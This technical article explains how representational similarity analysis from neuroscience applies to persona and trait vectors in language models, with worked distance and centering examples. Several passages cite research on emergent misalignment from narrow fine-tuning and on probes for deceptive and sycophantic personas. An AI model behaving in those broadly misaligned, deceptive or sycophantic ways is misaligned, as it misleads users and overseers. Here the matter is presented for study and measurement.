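# Lessons from neuroscience similarity analysis for comparing persona representations in language models

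## How similarity analysis works and how persona vectors are made

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how different systems represent the same things. Neuroscientists developed it to study brain activity. They record a brain region's response to each picture in a set, measure the distance between each pair of responses, and use the full set of distances to describe what the region represents. Researchers who study large language models now make similar measurements on personas, the characters a model can play. A chatbot normally writes as a helpful assistant, but after a short instruction it will write as a pirate or a ghost. As it writes, every layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers average these activations over many tokens to get the model's pattern for that persona.

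Persona researchers typically want to know whether a model represents persona A more like B than like C, and whether the same holds in another model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of ways to make models less sycophantic, gives an example. Three of its roles are critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate, Judge), while Peacekeeper and Pacifist are conciliatory. The study compares role vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Skeptic and Devil's Advocate score 0.64 in a Gemma model and 0.71 in a Qwen model, and Peacekeeper and Pacifist score 0.85 and 0.79, as one would expect of similar roles. But in Gemma, Judge is closer to Peacekeeper, at 0.65, than to either of the other critics. Gemma may represent a judge mainly as someone who settles disputes, or the ranking may come from how the vectors were made and would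 change under a different method.

### The three steps

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) divides RSA into three steps. First, the researcher chooses a brain region and estimates one activity pattern for each condition. A condition is an item whose representation the researcher compares with others, which is a stimulus in neuroscience and a persona here. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the pattern is a list of response strengths, one for each voxel (a small block of brain tissue). For recordings from single neurons, it might be a list of spike counts.

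The second step is to compute the distance between every pair of patterns and put the results in a table called the dissimilarity matrix (RDM in the literature). Each condition has a row and a column. The diagonal is all zeros because the distance from a pattern to itself is zero, and the halves on either side of it mirror each other, so n conditions give n(n − 1)/2 distinct distances.

In the third step, the researcher compares this matrix with another one for the same conditions. The second matrix may come from a different brain region, another species, a computational model or people's judgements of similarity. Researchers usually correlate the distances in the two matrices. Many use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how each matrix ranks the pairs by distance.

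*Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that introduced the method, begins with the difficulty of matching the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain recording. Nobody knows which voxel corresponds to which artificial neuron, and there are usually more of one than of the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that building such a mapping generally takes a separate set of experimental data. A distance between two conditions needs no mapping, because the researcher computes it within one system. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses the analogy of comparing the urban layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The cities differ enormously in size, but one can still ask whether places that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other.

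Language models pose the same problem. Two models from different companies usually have activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 17th number in one does not correspond to the 17th number in the other. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) applies all three steps to Mistral-7B, an open language model, and to the American public, which has no units at all. The conditions are 169 demographic groups, each defined by a pair of attributes such as Asian and Hindu. For the model, Robbani prompts Mistral with a description of each group, records the activation at the last token, and computes cosine distances between groups. For the public, the distance between two groups is the average Wasserstein distance between their answers to up to 300 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability would have to move,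 and how far, to turn one group's distribution of answers into the other's. A Spearman correlation then compares the two matrices. Robbani can compare the same survey matrix with a matrix from a single attention head, whose output has 128 numbers, or with one from the model's main activation vector, which has 4,096.

This flexibility has a drawback, because the distances RSA compares preserve the arrangement of the conditions but not its orientation. Two models can have identical distance matrices while using unrelated directions to separate the same personas, so a match between matrices doesn't show how to map a direction found in one model onto the other.

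### Three distances, worked by hand

Step two requires a choice of distance. For two patterns a and b, the squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences between them, unit by unit:

d²(a, b) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It depends on the angle between the patterns and ignores their lengths:

d_cos(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a · a. Correlation distance is the same formula with one extra operation beforehand: from each pattern, subtract that pattern's own average across units. (Centering, by contrast, subtracts the mean pattern across conditions.)

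Take a toy model with three units and three personas, whose patterns are A = (6, 12, 12), B = (3, 6, 6) and C = (12, 12, 6). The squared Euclidean distance from A to B is 3² + 6² + 6² = 81. From A to C it is 6² + 0² + 6² = 72, and from B to C it is 9² + 6² + 0² = 117. The dissimilarity matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 81 | 72 |
| B | 81 | 0 | 117 |
| C | 72 | 117 | 0 |

By this measure A is more like C than like B, but by cosine distance A is more like B. The lengths of A, B and C are 18, 9 and 18. B is A at half strength, and the dot product A · B is 162, so their cosine is 162/(18 × 9) = 1 and their distance is 0. The dot product A · C is 288, so the cosine is 288/(18 × 18) = 0.89 and the distance is 0.11. B and C are also 0.11 apart.

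Correlation distance first subtracts each pattern's average (10, 5 and 10), which leaves (−4, 2, 2), (−2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, −4). A and B still point in the same direction, so their distance is still 0. But the correlation between A and C is −12/24 = −0.5, so their distance is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2. A and C are negatively correlated despite having a cosine of 0.89, because most of what they had in common was a high average.

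All three answers are valid. Squared Euclidean distance reflects differences in both direction and length, and it ranks pairs exactly as cosine distance does when all the patterns have the same length. Whether length matters depends on the question. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the vector for the assistant character has an average length of 17.47 in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 8.85 in low-resource ones. A cosine comparison would not show that difference. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe correlation distance as a popular choice in neuroscience because it disregards a region's overall level of activation, which other analyses already cover. The average over a language model's units has no such established meaning, which weakens the case for removing it.

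Step three needs a second matrix. Suppose another model, with any number of units, gives squared Euclidean distances of 20 for A–B, 50 for A–C and 60 for B–C. From nearest to farthest, the first model ranks the pairs A–C, A–B, B–C, and the second ranks them A–B, A–C, B–C. Spearman's correlation between the two lists is 0.5. With only three pairs, this is very weak evidence of similarity, because half of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that high. A set of 275 personas, by contrast, has 37,675 pairs.

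### Trait vectors

All of this assumes one pattern per persona, and that pattern depends on how the researcher extracts it. Most current work uses one of two methods.

Chen and colleagues published the method for making trait vectors in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes an automated pipeline that starts from a trait's name, such as "evil", and a plain-language description. The pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours and takes the difference in neural activity between responses that show the trait and responses that do not. The team focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

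Later studies that reuse the recipe show it step by step. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. For "impolite", the example pair in Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asks on one side for harsh replies and on the other for respectful ones. Next comes a list of questions that give the trait a chance to appear without asking for it. The model under study answers every question under every prompt, and each answer is one rollout. A separate judge model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researcher discards the responses that failed to follow their prompt. Finally the researcher collects the activations at the response tokens, averages them, and subtracts one mean from the other at each layer:

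trait vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The settings differ between studies. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used five versions of each instruction and 20 questions per trait, and kept a response only if the judge scored it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism from 50 moral dilemmas, with five instructions encouraging altruism and five discouraging it. They kept a question only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the paired non-altruistic response scored below 50.

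Filtering by pairs keeps the same questions on both sides of the subtraction, so their subject matter largely cancels. It may not cancel if the researcher filters each side separately. For example, if a model refuses to play evil whenever a question concerns medicine, the medical questions drop out of the "evil" mean but stay in the other one. The resulting vector then points partly towards evil and partly away from medicine.

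The choice of negative pole also matters. Wu and Henriksson contrast each trait with its opposite, so their "evil" vector runs from good to evil. In Sun and Zhang's experiments, Qwen 2.5-7B with no instruction behaved much as it did under the selfish instructions, both in the judge's ratings and along the altruism vector. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness and altruism may not lie on a single line. In either case, a low score on the altruism vector does not distinguish an actively selfish persona from one that behaves like the default.

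Researchers must also decide which tokens and which layer to read the activations from. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions of each vector, using the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the last token of the prompt. They used the response average in their experiments and took it from a layer about halfway through the network. Sun and Zhang also averaged over the response, but at layer 20 of 28.

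### Role vectors and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues wanted to map the whole range of characters a model can play, so they started with characters rather than traits. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from gamer and editor to oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and one set of 240 questions for all roles. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters, for example "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered every question under each prompt, which gave 1,200 rollouts per role for each model.

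A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored each response from 0, for an outright refusal, to 3, for a response that plays the role completely and never mentions being an AI. A score of 2 meant that the model still identified itself as an AI but showed some features of the role. Lu and colleagues separated the "fully" and "somewhat" role-playing responses and made a vector from each group that had at least ten responses. Each role vector is the mean activation of the residual stream at the middle layer, taken over all the response tokens in the group. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of the network reads and adds to.

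The filter leaves each model with a different set of vectors. One role can yield two, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and the final number was 448 in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama. RSA needs the same conditions on both sides, so a comparison between Qwen and Llama has to leave out every vector that only one of them produced. The vectors in a dissimilarity matrix also rest on very unequal amounts of data, since the number of responses averaged into each may range from ten to more than a thousand.

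For the default Assistant the team generated another 1,200 rollouts with the same questions. Four system prompts told the model to behave normally ("Respond as yourself", for instance), and a fifth pass used no system prompt. The Assistant Axis is a simple subtraction:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of all "fully role-playing" role vectors

The positive end of the Assistant Axis points towards the model's ordinary behaviour and the negative end towards the average of the other characters, so the axis depends on which characters are included. Lu and colleagues also centered the role vectors and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component resembled the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They still recommend computing the axis by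 subtraction, because the first component may not have this meaning in every model.

A role vector is the model's average activation while it plays a character, whereas a trait vector is the difference between two average activations, as is the Assistant Axis. The cosine between two role vectors therefore reflects everything that all of the model's responses have in common, most of which is subtracted out of a trait vector. As a result, a cosine of 0.8 between two role vectors doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity as it would between two trait vectors.

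The two methods can still produce similar directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* applies the method of Chen and colleagues to the assistant character, with five roles as the negative pole, and obtains a vector whose cosine similarity with the published Assistant Axis is 0.831, an angle of about 34 degrees. That is close for vectors with thousands of dimensions. But some of the agreement is due to the choice of the five roles, which came from the far negative end of the Assistant Axis.

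### Matching a persona experiment to a brain experiment

Neuroscientists' advice on RSA is meant for experiments with conditions, trials, scanning runs and subjects. Persona experiments have a counterpart for each of these.

| Brain experiment | Persona experiment | In Lu and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (a stimulus) | Persona | 275 roles and the default Assistant |
| Trial (one presentation of a stimulus) | Response | 1,200 per persona, before filtering |
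| Scanning run (a block of trials that covers the conditions) | Question set | 240 shared questions, which a researcher can divide into sets |
| Subject | Language model | Three models |

The comparison in the first row is inexact, because a stimulus is often a single picture, whereas each role is defined by five different system prompts. A persona is closer to a category of pictures, and its pattern depends partly on which examples the researcher included.

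The analogy between scanning runs and question sets works well when every persona answers the same questions, because an odd question then affects every persona, just as a quirk of one run affects all the conditions in it. But vectors for different traits often come from different questions. Sun and Zhang's moral dilemmas suit altruism, for example, and another trait would call for other questions. A comparison between two trait vectors can therefore pick up differences between the question sets.

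Treating models as subjects is the loosest of the four matches. Schütt explains in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that to draw conclusions about people and stimuli in general, researchers must treat both the subjects and the conditions as random samples from larger populations. Gemma, Qwen and Llama are not a random sample, because Lu and colleagues chose them from the available open models to cover several families and sizes within their computing budget. A pattern that appears in all three is encouraging, but three subjects would be a small group even in a brain study. Some models also share the same units, which no two people do. Lu and colleagues could therefore compare role vectors from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma directly, without a dissimilarity matrix.

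Brain recordings vary more than model activations when the same input is repeated. When a person sees the same photograph twice, the scanner records two different patterns, because both the brain and the instrument fluctuate. A language model given the same tokens produces nearly the same activations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe recomputing a model's internal state from a transcript as nearly deterministic, apart from slight numerical drift caused by the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Sun and Zhang's procedure relies on this, because it feeds finished responses back through the model to record the activations.

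Persona vectors are still noisy, but the noise enters earlier, when someone writes the prompts, picks the questions and samples the responses. Different choices or samples would have produced different text and therefore a different vector. When two models process the same text, their vectors can also share this noise. To compare the two versions of Gemma, Lu and colleagues ran the base model on responses written by the instruction-tuned model. Any random quirks in those responses affected both sets of vectors, which makes the two models look more alike than they would if each had written its own responses.

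Neuroscientists estimate noise by measuring the same condition again. A persona researcher needs new text for each repeat, because passing the same transcripts through the model again produces almost exactly the same vector, whether it was computed from ten responses or ten thousand.

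## What subtracting the mean does to similarity

Researchers often center a model's role vectors by subtracting the average of all the personas' vectors from each one, which removes what they have in common. Centering doesn't change the Euclidean distances between the vectors, but it can change their cosine similarities so much that a persona's nearest neighbour becomes its most distant one.

### Why cosines change and Euclidean distances do not

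Let m be the mean pattern. The difference between two centered patterns is

(a − m) − (b − m) = a − b

so m cancels and every Euclidean distance stays the same. A cosine measures the angle between two lines drawn from zero to the patterns, and centering moves zero to the middle of the set of personas. *Representational models*, a paper on methods for analysing brain activity patterns, concentrates on Euclidean distances and their noise-adjusted relatives partly for this reason. They don't depend on the resting baseline, the level of activity that counts as zero.

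In a model with three units, three personas might have the vectors P = (10, 1, 0), Q = (10, 0, 1) and R = (10, −1, −1). All three have a large value in the first unit, so the raw cosine between any two is about 0.98 or 0.99. Their mean is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1), and the cosine between P and Q falls to 0.

Adding a fourth persona, T = (10, 3, 3), moves the mean to (10, 0.75, 0.75). After centering, P becomes (0, 0.25, −0.75) and Q becomes (0, −0.75, 0.25). Their dot product is −0.375 and each has a squared length of 0.625, so their cosine is −0.6, even though the original P and Q haven't changed.

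| Pair | Squared Euclidean distance | Raw cosine | Centered cosine, without T | Centered cosine, with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.60 |
| P and R | 5 | 0.98 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| Q and R | 5 | 0.98 | −0.71 | 0.45 |

Adding T to the set makes P more similar to R than to Q by centered cosine, although Q is closer to P by Euclidean distance and by raw cosine. This happens because P and R now both lie on the opposite side of the mean from T. Centered cosine measures whether two personas differ from the average persona in the same direction, and that average depends on every persona in the set.

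Centering also forces some of the relationships to be negative. The centered patterns c₁, …, c_K add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying it out gives

0 = ‖Σᵢ cᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖² + Σ_{i≠j} cᵢ · cⱼ

The first sum is positive unless all the patterns are identical, so the dot products in the second must add up to a negative number that cancels it. If every centered pattern has the same length r, the first sum is Kr². The second covers K(K − 1) ordered pairs, each contributing r² times a cosine, and therefore

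mean cosine = −Kr² / (K(K − 1)r²) = −1/(K − 1)

With only two personas, the cosine between them after subtracting the mean is always −1, so a researcher who finds that a centered hero and villain are exact opposites has learned nothing about the model. The average cosine between pairs is −0.5 with three personas and −0.25 with five. With 275 it is −0.004, which is too small to matter.

Subtracting the mean can also distort similarities in a large set. When the centered patterns differ in length, their average dot product is still negative, but their average cosine may not be. Suppose 99 personas are practically identical and one lies far away. The outlier shifts the mean slightly towards itself, so after centering, the other 99 all point away from it and have cosines near 1 with each other. The small differences among the 99 barely affect these cosines.

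### Two different means

Pearson correlation also subtracts a mean, but that mean is a single number, the pattern's own average over units, whereas centering subtracts a whole pattern. Papers that warned against "subtracting the mean pattern" before computing correlations prompted *mean pattern subtraction confusion* (2018), a post on a blog about analysing brain activity patterns. The warning seemed odd at first, since correlation ignores a constant added to every value in a pattern. The post compares normalizing each trial separately with subtracting the mean pattern, using five invented trials from a region with four voxels. The second trial is the first plus 15 in every voxel, and the third is the first doubled. Normalizing each trial separately makes these three identical, which changes the Euclidean distances but leaves every correlation unchanged. Subtracting the mean pattern changes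 the correlations but not the distances.

Pearson correlation therefore can't replace centering. P's own average is 3.67, and subtracting it from each unit leaves (6.33, −2.67, −3.67). The first unit still dominates, and the correlations among P, Q and R all stay above 0.98. These personas share a pattern that is high in one unit and low in the others, and subtracting the same number from every unit can't remove it. If a paper describes its vectors only as "mean-subtracted", readers can't tell which mean it subtracted.

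### The warning from brain imaging

By 2013, fMRI researchers commonly centered their data by subtracting the mean pattern across conditions, a step sometimes called "cocktail blank normalization". The aim was to remove the effect of voxels that respond strongly to everything, perhaps because of noise, and so raise the correlations between all conditions. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) argued that the mean is a poor estimate of this common activity because it also contains the signal specific to each condition. With n conditions, centering replaces each pattern with (n − 1)/n of itself minus 1/n of every other pattern, so each condition's centered pattern depends on all the others.

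Their simulation had two conditions, faces and houses, with responses from 100 voxels in two halves of the data (even and odd scanning runs). They set the correlation between the two face patterns at about 0.7 and all other correlations at about 0.3. The 0.3 stood for the common activity, so the simulated region carried a signal for faces and nothing specific to houses. Then they subtracted the mean separately within each half.

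Within each half, faces and houses became perfectly anti-correlated, as they must when K = 2. Across halves, the face–face and house–house correlations took the same positive value, while faces and houses became negatively correlated. If all the patterns start with a variance of 1, the covariance between the two centered face patterns is (0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.1, and each has a variance of (1 + 1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.35, so their correlation is 0.29. The two centered house patterns also correlate at 0.29, because each is the face pattern from the same half with its sign reversed. A researcher looking only at the centered data would conclude that the region represents houses as reliably as faces.

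A persona experiment could produce the same illusion. Suppose a model largely ignores the instruction to play a witness and answers as it normally would. After centering, the witness vector is the model's ordinary pattern minus the average pattern across all the characters. That difference will be stable across sets of questions, so it will look like a distinct and reliable witness persona.

Garrido and colleagues found that one kind of inference remains valid after centering. If patterns for the same condition correlate more strongly across halves of the data than patterns for different conditions do, the region distinguishes the conditions. But a condition's correlation with itself across halves no longer measures its reliability. A negative correlation between two conditions also doesn't show that the brain represents them as opposites, since subtracting the mean makes the correlations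 average roughly zero. Centering can also change how pairs rank by similarity, which is a problem for RSA. This is most likely when one condition has a much larger variance than the rest, or when some pairs share much more signal than others.

In simulations of visual cortex, subtracting the mean can reorder similarities so much that two different coding schemes become hard to tell apart. The simulations compare two ways a brain area might represent stripes tilted at five angles. In one, the angle between two activity patterns follows the angle between the stripes. In the other, stripes tilted equally far to the left and to the right produce activity patterns in the same direction. In the most striking case, the two schemes' ranked correlation distances have almost nothing in common before centering (r² = 0.07) and are nearly the same afterwards (r² = 0.96).

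Garrido and colleagues advise researchers to use the original data without centering it. They say that removing the common activity may be important when the covariance between all conditions is extremely high, or when someone wants to compare the size of correlations across brain regions. For those cases, they suggest a statistical model that estimates the common pattern separately from the signal. In language models, the covariance between all conditions is often extremely high.

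### The case for centering: anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's activations to share one large common component, which makes all raw cosines high. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), an early study of the problem, explains why this makes a raw cosine hard to interpret. Suppose a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, while two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.99. The same word in two contexts then differs more than two random words do, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters.

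*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the common component in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 by averaging the activations for each type of token, then taking the mean of those averages. This overall mean gets much longer in the deeper layers. Its length rises from 35 to 379 in GPT-2, and in Gemma-2 it starts at 25 and reaches 424. The token averages lie fairly close to the overall mean. Their typical distance from it is about 0.8 times its length in GPT-2's early and middle layers, 0.3 times at GPT-2's last layer, and 0.6 to 0.7 times in Gemma-2's deeper layers.

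These ratios can be converted into cosines. If two patterns each depart from the mean by ρ times its length, in directions at right angles to each other and to the mean, their raw cosine is 1/(1 + ρ²). A ratio of 0.65 gives 0.70 and a ratio of 0.3 gives 0.92, even though the two patterns have nothing in common beyond the mean. Role vectors probably have a smaller ratio still, since each one averages over many thousands of tokens and the differences between individual words largely cancel. According to Implicit Personalization's *Analysis*, the documentation for a persona-vector toolkit, the toolkit's cosine function centers by default because a shared component otherwise pushes raw cosines toward 1.

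Subtracting the mean can greatly change similarity scores. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked the average embeddings of a population of agents over two months. The cosine similarity between consecutive time steps was about 0.96. Subtracting the mean embedding for the whole period lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.39. Most of the apparent stability had come from a direction that all the embeddings shared.

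Even so, strong anisotropy does less harm to a ranking than to the individual values. Write two patterns as m + u and m + v, where u and v are small and at right angles to the large common component m. Then, approximately,

1 − cosine ≈ ‖u − v‖² / (2‖m‖²)

The raw cosine distance is approximately the squared Euclidean distance divided by a constant. This gives 2/200 = 0.010 for P and Q and 5/200 = 0.025 for P and R, both correct to three decimal places. A rank correlation between dissimilarity matrices isn't affected by how small all the distances are, but a human reader might well decide that personas with a cosine of 0.98 are practically the same.

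The 2019 study used a gentler correction than centering. It estimated the average cosine between randomly chosen words and subtracted it from each result. The equivalent for personas would be to report how far a pair's cosine lies above or below the average for all pairs. This makes the values easier to read and keeps the pairs in the same order, so it doesn't affect a rank-based comparison.

Centered cosines can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a low average does not show that a model's personas are diverse. *IsoScore* (2021), a paper on measuring how evenly embeddings fill their space, shows that the average cosine between random points is about zero once the mean is zero, however the points are distributed. This follows from the −1/(K − 1) formula. For example, if half the personas sat at one point and half at another, the average centered cosine would still be close to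 zero.

The common component can also be concentrated in a few units. *IsoScore* reports that the values in GPT-2's mean vector range from −32 to 198. Earlier work summarized in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosines in such models. Centering removes the large average of such a unit but not its variation between personas, so a unit that also varies a great deal can still dominate the centered cosines.

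### Raw and centered vectors in persona research

Lu and colleagues used raw vectors for some analyses and centered ones for others. They described each principal component of the centered role vectors by the roles with the highest and lowest cosines to it. Separately, they ranked roles by their cosine with the default Assistant's mean activation, and for this ranking they mention no centering. Since the first component has Assistant-like roles at one end, both methods should identify the characters that most resemble the Assistant. These are the top five from each:

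| Model | Highest cosine with the default Assistant | Assistant end of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Qwen | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

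Only Llama's lists overlap, with interpreter and reviewer in both. At the other end no model has any overlap. In Llama the lowest cosines belong to procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist and zealot, while the far end of the component has ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard. (An appendix gives another first-component list for Gemma and assigns the one above to the base model. Neither shares a role with Gemma's cosine ranking.)

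Five names from a list of several hundred are a small sample, and two fairly similar rankings could disagree there. The rankings also use different reference vectors, so centering may not account for the whole mismatch. But there is a reason to expect the raw ranking to behave differently. Let the mean role vector be m, the default Assistant m + a, and some role m + u. When m is large, the raw cosine mostly follows the squared distance between the role and the Assistant:

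‖u − a‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖a‖² − 2 u · a

This distance grows with ‖u‖, which measures how far the role departs from the average. A character with an extreme style will therefore tend to get a low cosine, whatever that style is, and a bland character will tend to get a high one. That would fit with generalist appearing in all three lists, and with fool, zealot and narcissist being at the bottom in both Gemma and Llama. A cosine with the first component depends only on the direction of the departure, not its strength.

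With the published vectors, a researcher could run a cleaner test by subtracting m from the default Assistant and every role, then ranking the roles again. If m is the mean of the fully role-playing vectors, the centered Assistant is exactly the Assistant Axis, so the new ranking would order the centered roles by their cosine with the axis. A new ranking close to the first component's would show that centering caused most of the mismatch.

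Anisotropy matters more for another result from Lu and colleagues. They compared the role vectors of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and found a cosine above 0.99 for every role, which they describe as "nearly identical". But P and Q, two different personas, also have a raw cosine of 0.99. The figure would be much more informative alongside the typical cosine between two different roles in one model. If that were 0.7, the two versions of Gemma would be very close, but if it were 0.99, the result would show only that they share a common component. The paper's comparison of principal components is better evidence because it uses centered vectors. The first three components have cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions, a strong but imperfect match.

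Many of the paper's other results don't depend on centering. Lu and colleagues tracked how a model's persona drifts during a conversation by projecting its activations onto the Assistant Axis, and subtracting a fixed mean would shift every projection by the same amount. They computed cosines between the axis and trait vectors "in raw activation space", but both are differences between averages, and subtracting one average from the other already removes most of the common component.

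*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which looks for directions that help detect deception and sycophancy, contains a similar mixture. Following Lu and colleagues, it subtracts the mean over all personas at each layer before principal component analysis. But one of its directions is the mean of the deceptive personas minus the mean of the honest ones, which centering does not change.

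### When the mean is the finding

In all these cases the mean is a nuisance, but when a researcher compares a model before and after further training, the change in the mean may be the main result.

A preliminary study from 2026 made such a comparison for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other situations. The study extracted role vectors from several baseline models and from fine-tuned versions of each, with between 48 and 200 roles in common for each family of models. For each role k it computed the shift dₖ, the fine-tuned vector minus the baseline vector. It then averaged the shifts into one vector, d̄, and asked what share of the total squared shift that single vector carries:

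share = K‖d̄‖² / Σₖ ‖dₖ‖²

The shift common to all roles accounted for most of the change, and no role moved against it. If each role had moved in its own random direction, the common shift's share would have been about 1/K for K roles, or roughly 1%. The remaining change also had some structure. Its leading direction accounted for between 17% and 54% of the remaining squared shift, compared with 1% to 3% expected by chance.

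Centering each model on its own mean would remove the main finding if fine-tuning shifts every persona equally. Suppose fine-tuning adds (0, 2, 2) to P, Q and R. The mean moves from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 2, 2), and separate centering turns P, Q and R into (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1) in both models. A researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had done nothing to the personas. Standard RSA with Euclidean distances cannot detect the shift even without centering, because adding the same vector to every persona leaves the distances between them unchanged. To detect it, the researcher has to subtract one model's vectors from the other's, which is possible here because the two models have the same units.

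It is less clear what the shift means. It seems to result from narrow fine-tuning in general, because personas also shifted together in one of the 2026 study's control models, which was narrowly fine-tuned but remained well behaved. However, pushing the activations back against the shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, though not in Llama. The study also measured how much further the assistant role had moved than the median role, in the direction away from the assistant's original position. Within each model family, misalignment was worse when this difference was larger, but each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only Qwen had enough for a significance test.

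*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the mean shift carries information, although it did not study personas. It examined 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. It ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference back to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered unrelated requests with recipes. The study then gave an AI agent these results and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times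 better at identifying specific details.

The 2025 study also gives a reason not to expect such a large shift everywhere. It suggests that the effect may be a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share one theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. Broader training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, may move personas in more varied ways, in which case the mean would capture less of the change.

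### When to center, and on which mean

Centering does not change Euclidean distances, differences between groups of personas, or changes along a fixed axis, so researchers can skip it for those measures. It is worth considering for cosines and correlations when the common component is large. To check this, researchers can divide the typical distance of a persona from the mean by the length of the mean. If the ratio is well below 1, the raw cosines will all be close to 1 and hard to interpret.

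The mean should come from a fixed, published set of personas, such as the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues, so that adding a persona to the comparison later doesn't change the cosines already reported. Each persona should count once. In their data, a role with both a "fully" and a "somewhat" version would otherwise count twice. The choice of set still affects the cosines, but studies that use the same set will share a reference point.

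For two versions of one model, it is best to subtract the original model's mean from both and report the difference between the two means separately. A pooled mean also preserves the shift, but it leaves the original personas on one side and the fine-tuned ones on the other, which raises the cosines within each model. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* notes a similar possibility in its data, where April and May may still lie around slightly different centers after one mean is subtracted from both, which could keep similarity positive over long gaps. Models with different units need separate means, computed over the same personas, and their overall positions are not comparable in any case.

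Any claim about which personas are most alike, or about two personas being opposites, needs both the raw and the centered results. Neither is always the better guide, and centering had mixed effects in Robbani's study of demographic groups. With ten or fewer personas, the report should also give −1/(K − 1), because centering alone makes the average cosine about −0.11 even with ten. If the raw and centered results rank the pairs differently, the researcher has to choose which claim to make. Raw cosines and Euclidean distances support the claim that two personas are close together, while centered cosines support the claim that they differ from the average persona in the same way.

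## Sources of noise in persona vectors and how to measure them

The noise in a persona vector comes from the text used to compute it, which varies with the wording of the system prompts, the choice of questions, the sampled responses and the judge's filter. How much each of these contributes, and whether it counts as noise, depends on the study.

### Where the variation comes from

The prompts "You are a weathered pirate captain" and "Answer like a cheerful pirate from a children's book" both ask for a pirate, but they will produce different text on almost every question. The choice of questions also matters, because a zealot and an accountant may disagree sharply about loyalty but give much the same advice about a medical bill. A set full of practical questions would therefore make them look more alike.

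Sampling adds variation because a model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this variation by making the model always take the most probable token. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does this in a shortened version of the trait-vector recipe, which generates one response for each combination of five prompt templates and twelve questions, while the original recipe samples ten per combination. At temperature 0, a second run gives the same vector, but the vector would still change with a new template or new questions.

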